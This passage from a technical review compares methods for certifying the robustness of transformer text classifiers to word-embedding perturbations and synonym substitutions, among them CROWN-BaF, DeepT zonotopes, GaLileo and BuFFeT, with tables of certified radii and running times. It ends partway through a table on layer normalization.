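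The sample is too small to support strong conclusions about the classifiers. If all ten sentences had a radius above some fixed ε, this would show, with 95% confidence, only that more than 74% of correctly classified sentences of at most 32 words do. Because the sample is restricted to such sentences, the figures don't cover longer reviews and can't be converted into a verified accuracy for the test set. They are also weak evidence about BERT itself. Shi and colleagues left out large pretrained models because the methods of the time could not verify them tightly, and their SST models are about ten percentage points less accurate than BERT-base.

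### Decay with depth

CROWN-BaF's radii also shrink with each added layer, though far more slowly than IBP's. On SST, the ℓ2 radius falls by 31% from one layer to two and by 45% from two to three. On Yelp, it falls by 69% and 52%.

The smaller certified radii of deeper models are more likely due to looser bounds than to greater fragility. When Shi and colleagues tried every word in the vocabulary as a replacement, the nearest one that flipped the label was at almost the same distance at every depth. Across the three SST models, that distance and the accuracy barely change, while the certified radius drops by 62%. This evidence is not conclusive, because a direct search among embeddings that match no word might have found a flip closer to the original.

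Zhang and colleagues later ran CROWN-BaF on deeper networks, again with ten sentences per model. For SST models with vectors of 256 entries, the average ℓ2 radius was 0.272 at three layers, 0.070 at six and 0.0042 at twelve, a steady decline by a factor of about 1.6 per layer. On Yelp, the radius fell from 0.125 at three layers to 0.0054 at six, a factor of about 2.8 per layer. If the SST rate continued, a network of 24 layers, the depth of BERT-large, would have a radius of around 0.00002.

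The same data show that an absolute radius means little outside its own study. For a three-layer SST model with 256-entry vectors, Zhang and colleagues report 0.272 and Shi and colleagues report 0.173. Both used the same verifier, but each group trained its own models and drew its own sentences, and the feed-forward layers in the newer models have 128 units instead of 512.

### A second word, and the cost in time

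Shi and colleagues also perturbed two words at once, under the ℓ2 norm and on sentences of at most 16 words.

| Layers | SST, one word | SST, two words | Yelp, one word | Yelp, two words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.454 | 0.229 | 0.483 | 0.290 |
| 2 | 0.315 | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.078 |
| 3 | 0.173 | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.035 |

Perturbing a second word roughly halves the certified radius. This is about what one would expect, because the verifier subtracts a term from the margin for each perturbed word. If the two terms are equally large, the margin reaches zero at half the ε. The match is only approximate because the two experiments used sentences of different lengths.

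To test whether mixing directions loosens the bounds, Shi and colleagues compared their method with purely forward and purely backward versions. The backward version needed so much computation that they had to shrink the models to a quarter of their width for this test. The radii below are therefore not comparable with those above.

| Version | SST, ℓ2 radius | SST, time | Yelp, ℓ2 radius | Yelp, time |
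|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 0.366 | 12.6 s | 0.599 | 12.4 s |
| Backward only | 0.439 | 178.8 s | 0.947 | 140.4 s |
| CROWN-BaF | 0.439 | 24.3 s | 0.946 | 26.0 s |

CROWN-BaF certifies almost the same radii as the backward version in between a seventh and a fifth of the time. The forward version is twice as fast as CROWN-BaF, but its radii are 17% smaller on SST and 37% smaller on Yelp. Even the fast versions are slower than verification of simpler networks. The original CROWN took 0.11 to 0.17 seconds per image on a network with two layers of 1,024 neurons, although on different hardware.

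### Do the radii reflect the model?

If slack dominated the bounds completely, a word's certified radius would be a poor measure of how much the classifier relies on that word. Shi and colleagues checked this on a one-layer SST model. SST has a sentiment label for every phrase, including single words, on a scale from 0 (very negative) to 4 (very positive). The distance between a word's label and the neutral value of 2 can therefore measure how much the word should matter.

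In each of 100 sentences, they picked the words with the smallest and the largest radius, after dividing each radius by the length of the word's embedding. The words with the smallest radius had an average distance from neutral of 0.57, compared with 0.47 for the words with the largest gradient, a common measure of sensitivity. The difference was much greater among the words ranked least important. Those with the largest radius averaged 0.01, so nearly all of them were neutral, while those with the smallest gradient averaged 0.40. On ten Yelp reviews, the words with the smallest radius included "terrible", "great", "best" and "perfect", and those with the largest were mostly full stops and "the".

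So for one layer, the radii carry information about the classifier. It is less clear that they would in deeper models. In the three-layer SST model, the most sensitive word of a sentence has an average radius of 0.169, compared with 0.173 for all words, so the radii barely distinguish the words. On Yelp the gap remains wide, at 0.042 compared with 0.072.

### Zonotopes

DeepT represents the possible values of the neurons as a zonotope. This describes each quantity as a central value plus a sum of error terms. Each error term is a fixed coefficient multiplied by a noise symbol, which stands for an unknown number between −1 and 1. Several quantities can contain the same noise symbol, and in this way the zonotope records that they move together. For example:

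x = 2 + e₁

y = 3 − e₁ + 0.5e₂

The range of a quantity is its centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute coefficients. Here x lies between 1 and 3, and y between 1.5 and 4.5. From these ranges alone, x + y could be anything from 2.5 to 7.5. But adding the two expressions cancels e₁ and leaves 5 + 0.5e₂, so the sum lies between 4.5 and 5.5. Addition and multiplication by constants are exact, so passing a zonotope through a linear layer adds no over-approximation.

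A ReLU whose input can have either sign does add slack. The verifier encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines and introduces a new noise symbol for the output's position between them. If the input is e₁, the lines are 0.5e₁ and 0.5e₁ + 0.5, and the output becomes 0.25 + 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₃. The lines have to be parallel because a noise symbol has a fixed coefficient, so it can only describe a gap of constant width. CROWN-BaF can choose the slope of each line separately.

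Albarghouthi traces the zonotope method to Girard's 2005 work on systems that combine continuous motion with discrete switching. Gehr and colleagues first applied it to neural networks in 2018. Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, then built a zonotope verifier for feed-forward, convolutional and residual networks with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh activations. *RNN-Guard* (2023) uses zonotopes for recurrent networks, and *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) still describes them as a good compromise between efficiency and expressiveness.

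### What DeepT adds for transformers

Ordinary noise symbols vary independently, so they describe a box. This suits an ℓ∞ perturbation, but a box around an ℓ2 or ℓ1 region contains many points that the adversary cannot reach. Bonaert and colleagues' multi-norm zonotope solves this by adding a second group of symbols, φ₁ to φ_d, that share a single limit. For an ℓ2 perturbation of size ε, entry k of the word's embedding is its original value plus εφₖ, and the squares of the φ's sum to at most 1.

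The range of a quantity then depends on the norm. The sum 0.3φ₁ + 0.4φ₂ can reach 0.7 if the two symbols vary independently, but only 0.5 under the shared ℓ2 limit and 0.4 under an ℓ1 limit. Errors that arise later, at ReLUs and inside attention, get ordinary symbols.

For the dot products in attention, the verifier multiplies the expressions out. The product of x and y from the example above is

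6 + e₁ + e₂ − e₁² + 0.5e₁e₂.

The first three terms have the right form. The last two are quadratic, and the verifier must replace them with a constant and a new noise symbol. Since e₁² lies between 0 and 1 and e₁e₂ between −1 and 1, the quadratic part lies between −1.5 and 0.5. The product therefore becomes 5.5 + e₁ + e₂ + e₃.

| Method | Lowest value of xy | Highest value of xy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 3.5 | 7.56 |
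| Zonotope | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| Zonotope, letting e₁² range from −1 to 1 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| Separate intervals | 1.5 | 13.5 |

The third row is a shortcut that does not use the fact that a square cannot be negative. It avoids checking pairs of symbols one by one, which is slow when there are thousands of them. The slack comes only from the quadratic part, as with the planes in CROWN-BaF.

DeepT splits softmax into separate steps, as CROWN-BaF does, but recovers some of the resulting loss by using the fact that attention weights always add up to 1. Suppose that the bounds for a two-word sentence are

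w₁ = 0.5 + 0.3e₁ + 0.1e₂

w₂ = 0.5 − 0.3e₁ + 0.1e₃.

Their sum is 1 + 0.1e₂ + 0.1e₃, which can range from 0.8 to 1.2 in the zonotope. The true sum is exactly 1, so e₃ must equal −e₂, and the verifier can eliminate e₃. The next step multiplies the values by these weights. If both words have the value 5, the attention head must output 5. The corrected expressions give exactly 5, while the original ones allow anything from 4 to 6.

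The main practical problem is the number of noise symbols, which grows with every layer. On a 32-word sentence, an attention layer with four heads computes 4,096 scores, and each score can add new symbols at several steps. If the vectors have 128 entries, the sentence has 4,096 neurons at each stage, and 4,096 symbols would require almost 17 million coefficients.

DeepT therefore merges symbols from time to time. An expression such as 1 + 2e₁ + 0.1e₂ − 0.05e₃ becomes 1 + 2e₁ + 0.15e₄. Its range is unchanged, so the bound remains sound. But if another neuron's expression also contained e₂ and e₃, the connection between the two is lost, and a later subtraction cannot cancel the shared terms. Merging only the symbols with small coefficients keeps this loss small.

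### DeepT's radii and the factor of 28

Bonaert and colleagues report that DeepT certifies average radii 28 times larger than the previous state of the art. That number needs a depth attached to it. Measurements by Zhang and colleagues on Yelp models with 128-entry vectors suggest that the advantage over CROWN-BaF is modest in shallow networks and grows quickly:

| Layers | CROWN-BaF, ℓ2 radius | CROWN-BaF, time | DeepT, ℓ2 radius | DeepT, time |
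|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.137 | 5.6 s | 0.194 | 24.1 s |
| 6 | 0.0056 | 26.8 s | 0.088 | 48.4 s |
| 12 | not reported | not reported | 0.025 | 112.4 s |

DeepT's radius is 1.4 times as large at three layers and about 16 times as large at six. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ ratios also grow with depth, reaching 11 and 19 at six layers. These results make a factor of 28 plausible for a deep network, but it would be badly misleading for a three-layer one.

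The figures for the two verifiers come from separate experiments, which may have used different sentences, but this can't explain the gap at six layers. When Zhang and colleagues ran CROWN-BaF on three other groups of ten Yelp sentences, sorted by length, the six-layer averages ranged from 0.0047 to 0.010, all far below 0.088.

DeepT's radii also shrink more slowly with depth, by a factor of about 1.3 per layer between three and six layers, compared with 2.9 for CROWN-BaF on the same kind of model. Between six and twelve layers, DeepT's factor is about 1.2. Neither verifier changes the network, so the difference between their rates must come from slack in the bounds. This suggests more strongly than the word substitutions do that much of the decay in CROWN-BaF's radii comes from the verifier.

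DeepT's gains require more time and memory. It took about four times as long as CROWN-BaF at three layers and nearly twice as long at six. According to the code repository for *DeepT*, a graphics card with 11 GB of memory is enough for the experiments with only CROWN-BaF and a variant called DeepT-Fast, but reproducing all the experiments takes 24 GB.

Huang and colleagues write that DeepT's verification results are no better than those of Shi and colleagues' backward propagation, but that DeepT is notably more efficient, whereas Zhang and colleagues call it more precise than CROWN-BaF and slower. Both descriptions can be right if Huang and colleagues mean the purely backward version, which took five to seven times as long as CROWN-BaF in the original tests. DeepT would then lie between CROWN-BaF and the purely backward version in both speed and tightness.

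If DeepT far exceeds CROWN-BaF on deep networks and still does not beat the purely backward version, then the backward version must also be much tighter than CROWN-BaF there. On this reading, the equal radii that Shi and colleagues found in the earlier timing experiment would hold only for models small enough for them to run the comparison.

### Certifying synonym replacements

DeepT's other experiment tests robustness to synonym substitutions instead of perturbations within a ball around an embedding. Each word in the sentence has a list of synonyms, and the adversary may replace any number of words at once. The number of possible sentences is the product of the number of options at each position, so ten positions with four options each give 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, sentences.

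Checking every combination of synonyms one by one is exact, but the time grows exponentially with the number of replaceable words. A zonotope can instead enclose all the options at a position in one region, so a single run of the verifier covers every combination. Bonaert and colleagues report a high success rate on sentences for which enumeration would take 100 to 1,000 times as long. They describe this as the first certification of transformers against synonym attacks on long sequences in which every word can change.

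These certificates are easier to interpret than a radius because they cover a list of sentences that a person can read. They are also not restricted to one or two words. But the region around a word's synonyms contains many vectors that correspond to no word, and the verifier has to prove the label for all of them. A proof may therefore fail because of a point that no replacement can produce.

The success rate is closer to verified accuracy than an average radius is, because the researchers fix the allowed changes in advance. But the success rate depends on the classifier as much as on the verifier. A model whose training keeps the computed bounds tight will pass more often than an ordinarily trained one, even with the same verifier and synonym lists.

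## Comparing verifiers: tighter bounds for products and softmax

Since 2023, several groups have tested replacements for CROWN-BaF's bounds on softmax and products. They keep the classifier fixed, so any increase in the certified radius comes from a better proof.

### Softmax with fewer straight lines

CROWN-BaF and DeepT bound every step of softmax with straight lines. In *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023) kept the curves wherever they could serve as bounds. An upper bound is useful if it is concave (bending downwards), because its tangents then lie above it and are valid linear bounds. A lower bound has to be convex so that its tangents lie below it.

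Write the first word's weight as p = 1/S, where S = 1 + Σ exp(sⱼ − s₁) and the sum runs over the other words. Let p_min and p_max be the lowest and highest weights that the score intervals allow. The first upper bound keeps S exact and replaces only the reciprocal with a line:

p ≤ p_max + p_min − p_max · p_min · S.

The second goes through logarithms. Since log p = −log S is already concave in the scores, only the final exponential needs a line:

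p ≤ [p_min log p_max − p_max log p_min − (p_max − p_min) log S] / (log p_max − log p_min).

Wei and colleagues proved that the logarithmic bound is never looser than the first bound, which is never looser than a bound that uses a line for every step.

The example again has two words whose scores lie between −1 and 1, so the first word's weight can be anything from 0.119 to 0.881. The table gives each upper bound when both scores are 0 and its highest value over the whole range of scores.

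| Upper bound on the weight | Both scores at 0 | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| True weight | 0.500 | 0.881 |
| A line for every step | 0.912 | 1.000 |
| Exact sum, line for the reciprocal | 0.790 | 0.881 |
| Logarithmic bound | 0.665 | 0.881 |
| Tangent to the logarithmic bound | 0.665 | 1.046 |
| GaLileo's plane (described below) | 0.671 | 0.881 |

At the centre, the bound with a line for every step is looser than the constant 0.881, which does not depend on the scores. The problem gets worse in longer inputs. In synthetic tests with 16 scores and wide intervals, this bound was at least ten times as loose as the constant for low-weight words.

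CROWN-style verifiers accept only linear functions, so Wei and colleagues used the tangent at the middle of the score ranges. This reintroduces a linear approximation, but only once per softmax. They tested it on small attention networks for MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. The largest gain in percentage points was on the medium-sized network, where the share of 500 test images certified as robust rose from 30.0% to 71.6%.

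On SST the gain was much smaller. The classifier has a single attention block with two heads of four entries each. After adversarial training (training on attacked inputs), its standard accuracy was about 75%. The table shows its verified accuracy when an adversary perturbs the sentence's embedding under the ℓ∞ norm.

| ε (ℓ∞) | A line for every step | Tangent to the logarithmic bound |
|---|---|---|
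| 0.02 | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 0.06 | 56.6% | 57.6% |
| 0.10 | 45.0% | 47.2% |
| 0.14 | 31.8% | 34.0% |
| 0.16 | 26.4% | 28.2% |

The better bound adds at most 2.2 percentage points. One likely reason is that the scores in this small model don't vary much. In the synthetic tests, the older bound was reasonably tight when the score intervals were narrow.

Of the new formulas, a variant that measures every score relative to the largest one did best on MNIST, while the plain logarithmic version did best on SST. All of them are sound, so a verifier can run several and accept a certificate from any of them. On MNIST, this raised the number of certificates from 2,572 to 2,628 out of 4,500.

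### GaLileo: softmax as a single function

Zhang and colleagues avoid splitting softmax altogether. Their verifier, GaLileo, uses the fact that a word's weight rises with its own score and falls with every other score. The weight is therefore highest at a known corner of the score intervals, where the word's own score is at its maximum and all the others are at their minimum. GaLileo's upper plane touches softmax at this corner and slopes down from it:

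upper plane = p_max − Σ aⱼtⱼ,

where tⱼ is the distance that score j has moved away from the corner. The slope aⱼ is the smaller of two numbers. One is the slope of softmax at the corner itself. The other is the average slope as score j crosses its whole interval while the other scores stay where they are. The lower plane starts from the opposite corner in the same way.

In the two-word example, these numbers are 0.105 and 0.190, so GaLileo uses 0.105. Its plane is almost as low as the logarithmic tangent at the centre and, unlike the tangent, never exceeds the highest possible weight.

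In earlier relaxations, the choice of lines depends on where each input's interval lies, with about three cases per input. Handling n scores jointly this way would take up to 3ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10¹⁵ for a sentence of 32 words. GaLileo computes each slope separately, so it needs only 2n cases, or 64 for the same sentence.

The following averages are for models with vectors of 128 entries, one perturbed word and the ℓ2 norm, over ten sentences per model.

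| Dataset | Layers | CROWN-BaF | GaLileo | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 3 | 0.328 | 0.337 | 1.03 |
| SST | 6 | 0.083 | 0.111 | 1.34 |
| SST | 12 | 0.0037 | 0.0047 | 1.27 |
| Yelp | 3 | 0.137 | 0.181 | 1.32 |
| Yelp | 6 | 0.0056 | 0.0081 | 1.45 |

The improvement adds almost no computing time. On the twelve-layer SST model, GaLileo took 52.5 seconds per word and CROWN-BaF took 53.8. Zhang and colleagues claim radii up to 3.24 times as large, but the highest ratio in their main table is 2.91, for a six-layer Yelp model under the ℓ1 norm. On SST the ratio is at most 1.38.

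Tighter softmax bounds also do little to slow the decay of certified radii with depth. On SST, both verifiers' radii shrink by a factor of about 1.7 per layer between six and twelve layers, though GaLileo's start out somewhat larger.

Zhang and colleagues also perturbed up to five words at once in three-layer models. They chose the words with the smallest individual radii, as a capable attacker would.

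| Perturbed words | SST, ℓ2 radius | Yelp, ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (average over all words) | 0.337 | 0.181 |
| 2 | 0.149 | 0.070 |
| 3 | 0.073 | 0.038 |
| 4 | 0.054 | 0.030 |
| 5 | 0.047 | 0.022 |

With five words perturbed, the SST radius is about a seventh of the single-word average. Part of the drop comes from the choice of words, because the first row averages over all words, including those that hardly matter. There are no CROWN-BaF figures for the same task, so the experiment doesn't measure how much GaLileo's softmax bound helps.

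### Against DeepT the result is mixed

The same group built GaLileo's softmax bound into a zonotope verifier and compared it with DeepT on Yelp. The last column of the table adds the linear version of GaLileo from the main experiment.

| Layers | DeepT, ℓ2 | Time | GaLileo with zonotopes, ℓ2 | Time | GaLileo, linear, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.194 | 24.1 s | 0.216 | 12.0 s | 0.181 |
| 6 | 0.088 | 48.4 s | 0.078 | 26.7 s | 0.0081 |
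| 12 | 0.025 | 112.4 s | 0.068 | 50.9 s | not reported |

The zonotope version is about twice as fast as DeepT at every depth. Its radius is 11% smaller than DeepT's at six layers but 2.7 times as large at twelve. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the ratio of its radius to DeepT's ranges from 0.82 to 3.11. Zhang and colleagues attribute the smaller radii to the shape of zonotopes, which requires parallel upper and lower bounds. GaLileo's two planes generally have different slopes, and forcing them to be parallel can cancel GaLileo's advantage.

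The last column matters more for choosing a verifier. At six layers, DeepT's radius is about 11 times that of linear GaLileo, even though DeepT still splits softmax into steps. Switching to zonotopes helps far more here than using a better softmax bound, which gave a factor of 1.45 on the same kind of model.

### The exact minimum over the score intervals

In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also turned their result about the ends of the score intervals into a fast calculation. It finds the minimum of the weighted sum Σ cⱼpⱼ, where pⱼ is the attention weight of word j and cⱼ is a fixed number measuring how much that word's value contributes to the margin. The minimum lies at a corner of the score intervals, but a sentence of K words has 2ᴷ corners.

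They proved that K + 1 of these are enough. Sort the words so that c₁ is the smallest coefficient and c_K the largest. At the minimum, the first m words have their highest scores and the rest have their lowest, for some m from 0 to K. With lⱼ and uⱼ as the ends of score j's interval, the candidates are

τₘ = [Σ_{j≤m} cⱼ exp(uⱼ) + Σ_{j>m} cⱼ exp(lⱼ)] / [Σ_{j≤m} exp(uⱼ) + Σ_{j>m} exp(lⱼ)],

and the smallest τₘ is the exact minimum.

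Suppose three words have coefficients −1, 0 and 2 and scores between −1 and 1. The four candidates are 0.33, −0.57, −0.34 and 0.33. The minimum is −0.57, which occurs when the first word's score is 1 and the other two are −1. For a 32-word sentence, the method checks 33 candidates instead of more than four billion.

The tests use synthetic score intervals and small image classifiers for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs, here in greyscale); none involves text. The largest gain came on a model that distinguishes the digits 0 and 1. At a pixel perturbation of 0.03, the share of correctly classified images that received a certificate rose from 20.3% with ordinary CROWN to 77.8%. The gain was smaller on a Fashion-MNIST model with a feed-forward part after the attention, from 5.6% to 14.0% of all test images at a perturbation of 0.02.

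The synthetic tests compare softmax bounds more directly. With 16 scores, the average lower bound was −0.539 for the logarithmic bound of Wei and colleagues, −0.460 for a reimplementation of GaLileo (the original code is not public), and −0.428 for the exact method. The best attack reached an average of 0.093, so solving softmax exactly closes only 18% of the gap between the logarithmic bound and the attack.

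The remaining gap comes from adversarial examples the attack may have missed and from information the intervals leave out, such as how the scores move together. α-CROWN, a version of CROWN that adjusts the slopes of its bounding lines by gradient descent, keeps some of that information. On one model with several attention heads and a residual connection, it certified 41.0% of images at a perturbation of 0.03, compared with 33.7% for the exact softmax method. At 0.05, α-CROWN certified 6.7% and the exact softmax method certified 16.3%.

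The method is also harder to apply to a deep text classifier, because another verifier has to supply the score intervals, and from the second layer on these already include the looseness of the bounds from earlier layers. The models in these experiments have only one attention block, so the results don't show how much this matters.

### Two planes for every product

CROWN-BaF encloses each product z = xy between two planes, but there is an equally good alternative to each. For the lower bound, the two candidates are

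L₁ = ly·x + lx·y − lx·ly

L₂ = uy·x + ux·y − ux·uy.

CROWN-BaF always uses L₁. Since both planes lie below the product, so does any weighted average of them:

L = (1 − α)L₁ + αL₂, with α between 0 and 1.

Every such average leaves the same volume between itself and the product. Shi and colleagues used this volume to call their plane optimal in 2020, but it gives no reason to prefer one α over another. The best α depends on how the rest of the network uses the product.

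Suppose that x and y both lie between −1 and 1. Then L₁ = −x − y − 1 and L₂ = x + y − 1, and their midpoint is the constant −1. Consider two possible margins:

| Margin | True minimum | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xy | −1 | −3 | −1 | −3 |
| xy + x + y | −1 | −1 | −3 | −5 |

Only the constant plane gives an exact bound on the first margin. L₁ gives an exact bound on the second, because its −x − y cancels the x + y that follows. A verifier that always uses the same plane will therefore give tight bounds on some networks and loose bounds on others.

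*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) had already used this average in an appendix. Two papers from 2026 made it central to a verifier for text transformers.

### Choosing the plane by optimization

Huang and colleagues tested two adjustable families of planes. One is the average above. The other starts from a curved lower bound, which for x and y between −1 and 1 is

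(x + y)²/2 − 1.

This surface is convex, and its average distance from the product is two thirds that of L₁ or L₂. Any plane tangent to it is a valid linear bound, so the verifier can adjust the point of contact.

The tangents are a poor choice because L₁ and L₂ give bounds that are at least as tight. A tangent with slope k is k(x + y) − k²/2 − 1. For any k between −1 and 1, a weighted average of L₁ and L₂ gives the plane k(x + y) − 1, which has the same slope and is higher by k²/2. Steeper tangents never rise above both L₁ and L₂. The curved surface is tighter than the planes, but replacing it with a tangent loses that advantage. Shifting and rescaling x and y extends this argument to any other intervals.

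The measured radii agree. These are averages under the ℓ2 norm over 60 choices of sentence and position for Yelp and 50 for SST.

| Dataset | Layers | Fixed planes | Tangent planes | Averaged planes | Gain from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 1 | 0.4657 | 0.4306 | 0.4680 | 0.5% |
| SST | 2 | 0.3291 | 0.3351 | 0.3362 | 2.2% |
| SST | 3 | 0.2706 | 0.2728 | 0.2786 | 3.0% |
| Yelp | 1 | 0.3065 | 0.3179 | 0.3232 | 5.4% |
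| Yelp | 2 | 0.2109 | 0.2108 | 0.2213 | 4.9% |
| Yelp | 3 | 0.1300 | 0.1356 | 0.1415 | 8.8% |

Averaging helps at every depth, but by less than 10%. The tangent version does worse than the fixed planes on one-layer SST models. With the best α, the averaged planes would never do worse than the fixed ones, since α = 0 reproduces them, but gradient descent does not always find that value. On one-layer SST models under the ℓ1 norm, the fixed planes gave the largest radius in 22 cases and the averaged planes in 21.

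Huang and colleagues report a larger radius than the baseline in more than 85% of cases, though many of the increases are small. In their introduction, they describe this as verifying 85% of the instances that existing methods cannot verify, a much stronger claim than their table supports. The optimization takes up to 100 seconds for one value of ε on a three-layer model, compared with up to 21 seconds for the fixed planes.

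### BuFFeT: the same average, reached through a ReLU

Liu and colleagues arrive at the same family of planes from a different direction. Wherever L₂ is higher than L₁, it is the better lower bound, so the best combination of the two is their maximum:

max(L₁, L₂) = L₁ + ReLU(L₂ − L₁).

This function is not linear, but αz is a valid lower bound for ReLU(z) whenever α is between 0 and 1. Replacing the ReLU with this line gives L₁ + α(L₂ − L₁), which is the weighted average above. The same construction works for the upper planes. Verifiers can therefore use well-studied methods for choosing the slope of a ReLU's lower line to bound the products in attention.

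The BuFFeT verifier borrows two of these methods. The first is a rule that sets α = 0 if L₂ − L₁ can fall further below zero than it can rise above it, and α = 1 in the opposite case.

The published formula for this rule computes the range of L₂ − L₁ from separate intervals for x and y. The maximum is then (ux − lx)(uy − ly) and the minimum is its negative, so the two sides always tie and the rule as written never favours either plane. However, the rule-based version produced different radii in the experiments, which suggests that the code computes the ranges in another way or that rounding breaks the ties.

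The second method treats every α as a variable. It computes the lower bound on the margin and its gradient with respect to each α, then updates the α values with Adam, a standard optimizer for training neural networks. A positive bound certifies robustness, so the search can stop once it finds one. In one example, the search started from random values with a bound far below CROWN-BaF's and took about 600 steps to exceed it. In another, CROWN-BaF's bound was negative, and the search reached a positive bound after about 800 steps.

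Liu and colleagues tested BuFFeT on ten models, with 140 tasks per model. Each task was to find the largest certified ε under the ℓ1 norm for one perturbed word. Eight of the models are ordinary transformers with one, two, three or six layers. The other two are versions of TinyBERT, a four-layer model distilled from BERT, meaning that it was trained to imitate the larger model.

With one layer, both versions matched CROWN-BaF on SST and were slightly better on Yelp. With six layers, the rule-based version certified radii up to 1.8 times as large as CROWN-BaF's, and the gradient-based version up to 3.6 times. On TinyBERT, the gain reached about 2.7 times on both datasets. These multiples are the largest observed, so they are not comparable with the average gains that Huang and colleagues report.

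The rule-based version of BuFFeT did worse than CROWN-BaF in a few cases on the six-layer Yelp model and on both TinyBERT models. The gradient-based version did worse once, on a three-layer Yelp model.

The gradient-based version is also very slow. These are average times to find one radius on SST:

| Model | CROWN-BaF | BuFFeT, rule | BuFFeT, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 s | 0.09 s | 5.8 s |
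| 3 layers | 1.05 s | 1.76 s | 102 s |
| 6 layers | 11.4 s | 12.6 s | 974 s |
| TinyBERT | 4.3 s | 5.3 s | 281 s |

At 974 seconds per position, checking every word of a 32-word sentence in the six-layer model would take almost nine hours.

TinyBERT, the model most similar to BERT in these comparisons, classifies 80.9% of SST sentences correctly. That is slightly worse than the transformers that Liu and colleagues trained for the same experiment and 12.6 percentage points below BERT-base. The TinyBERT result shows that the verifier can handle a BERT-like architecture with four layers, but it is much weaker evidence about classifiers that reach BERT's accuracy.

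### Splitting the problem into cases

The verifiers described so far all compute one bound for the whole perturbation region. Branch and bound instead divides a problem it cannot solve into smaller ones. It picks a neuron, cuts its range in two, and computes a new bound for each half, which is tighter because the range is narrower. If both halves have a positive margin, the proof is complete; otherwise the verifier cuts again.

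In ReLU networks the cut is always at zero, but a product has no such natural point. GenBaB, the verifier of Shi, Jin and colleagues, therefore computes good cutting points in advance and stores them in a lookup table. Building the table took about 12 minutes for an image transformer. GenBaB chooses which neuron to cut by estimating how much each possible cut would raise the final bound.

They tested GenBaB on image transformers with one or two layers, adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. The perturbation was one step on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, and verification was limited to 300 seconds per image. The table counts certified images.

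| Layers, heads | DeepT | No splitting | Splitting only ReLUs | GenBaB | Images no attack had flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 0 | 1 | 47 | 49 | 67 |
| 1, 6 | 1 | 3 | 70 | 72 | 92 |
| 2, 3 | 0 | 11 | 63 | 65 | 72 |
| 2, 6 | 1 | 7 | 55 | 56 | 69 |

GenBaB certifies 242 of the 300 images, while the same system without splitting certifies 22. Splitting only the ReLUs certifies 235. Also splitting the products, exponentials and other curved operations adds seven images, so most of the gain comes from splitting the feed-forward parts.

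DeepT's numbers are low partly because Shi, Jin and colleagues first removed from the test every image that plain CROWN, a fast verifier, could certify. DeepT's count over all images would be higher.

On the MNIST attention networks from Wei and colleagues, with a perturbation of 0.02 and 500 images per network, GenBaB raised the number of certified images from 406 to 450 on the smallest network, from 358 to 455 on the middle one and from 206 to 232 on the largest. On the largest network, the attack failed on 482 images, and more than half of those are undecided, meaning neither certified nor successfully attacked.

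GenBaB's published experiments include no text classifier. Splitting would be less practical on one, because each case requires another bound computation. If one bound on a deep text transformer takes several seconds, the verifier can process fewer than a hundred cases in 300 seconds, unless it can handle many at once.

### How much the ratios are worth

Few of these methods have met each other on text.

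| Method | What it tightens | Deepest text model | Compared on text with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic bound | softmax | one attention block | a line for every step |
| GaLileo | softmax | 12 layers | CROWN-BaF; DeepT on Yelp |
| Vertex-Softmax | softmax | none | none |
| Tangent and averaged planes | products | 3 layers | the fixed planes of 2020 |
| BuFFeT | products | 6 layers | CROWN-BaF; logarithmic bound on one model |
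| GenBaB | all nonlinear steps | none | none |

CROWN-BaF is a weak baseline for deep models in 2026, although Liu and colleagues still call it the state of the art. BuFFeT's largest gain over CROWN-BaF is a factor of 3.6, at six layers under the ℓ1 norm. Zhang and colleagues found that DeepT's ℓ1 radius on a six-layer Yelp model was 11 times CROWN-BaF's. The two studies used models of different widths, so these results don't prove that DeepT would beat BuFFeT, but a comparison against DeepT could be less favorable to BuFFeT.

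Liu and colleagues ran the only direct test of a softmax method against a product method on text. On a three-layer SST model with a fixed ε, the logarithmic softmax bound raised the lower bound on the margin by 1.18% on average, BuFFeT by 0.46%, and the two together by 1.61%. The combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains, as one would expect if the methods remove different errors, but neither method makes much difference at this depth.

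Differences between trained models can easily exceed such gains. With the same fixed planes, Huang and colleagues measured an ℓ2 radius for a three-layer SST model that was 56% larger than Shi and colleagues reported in the original study. Averaging the planes increased the radius by only another 3%.

Percentage gains also don't show how small the radii become. On SST, GaLileo increases the certified radius by 27% at twelve layers and 3% at three layers, but the absolute increases are 0.001 and 0.009, respectively. Even after the improvement, the twelve-layer model's certified radius is 0.0047, about one seventieth of the three-layer model's. BERT-base also has twelve layers, but its vectors are six times as long and it includes a normalization step that GaLileo's test models leave out.

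## Changing the model: what makes a transformer checkable

The verifiers compared so far leave the classifier unchanged. Some researchers have instead changed it, either by replacing the operations that loosen the bounds most or by using a much smaller network. The resulting certificate covers the changed network, and it extends to the original only if someone also proves that the two networks give the same label throughout the perturbation region.

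### Layer normalization without the division

Shi and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation from layer normalization because dividing loosens the bounds, and they measured the effect in an appendix. They trained three versions of each model: one with standard layer normalization, one that only subtracts the mean, and one with no normalization. The table gives averages under the ℓ2 norm for one perturbed word. Its last column gives the distance to the nearest vocabulary word that changes the label.

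| Dataset, layers | Normalization | Standard accuracy | Certified radius | Nearest label-changing word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 1 | standard | 83.0% | 0.013 | 15.63 |
| SST, 1 | no division | 83.2% | 0.454 | 0.66 |
| SST, 1 | none | 83.0% | 0.447 | 0.63 |
| SST, 2 | standard | 82.5% | 0.003 | 15.65 |
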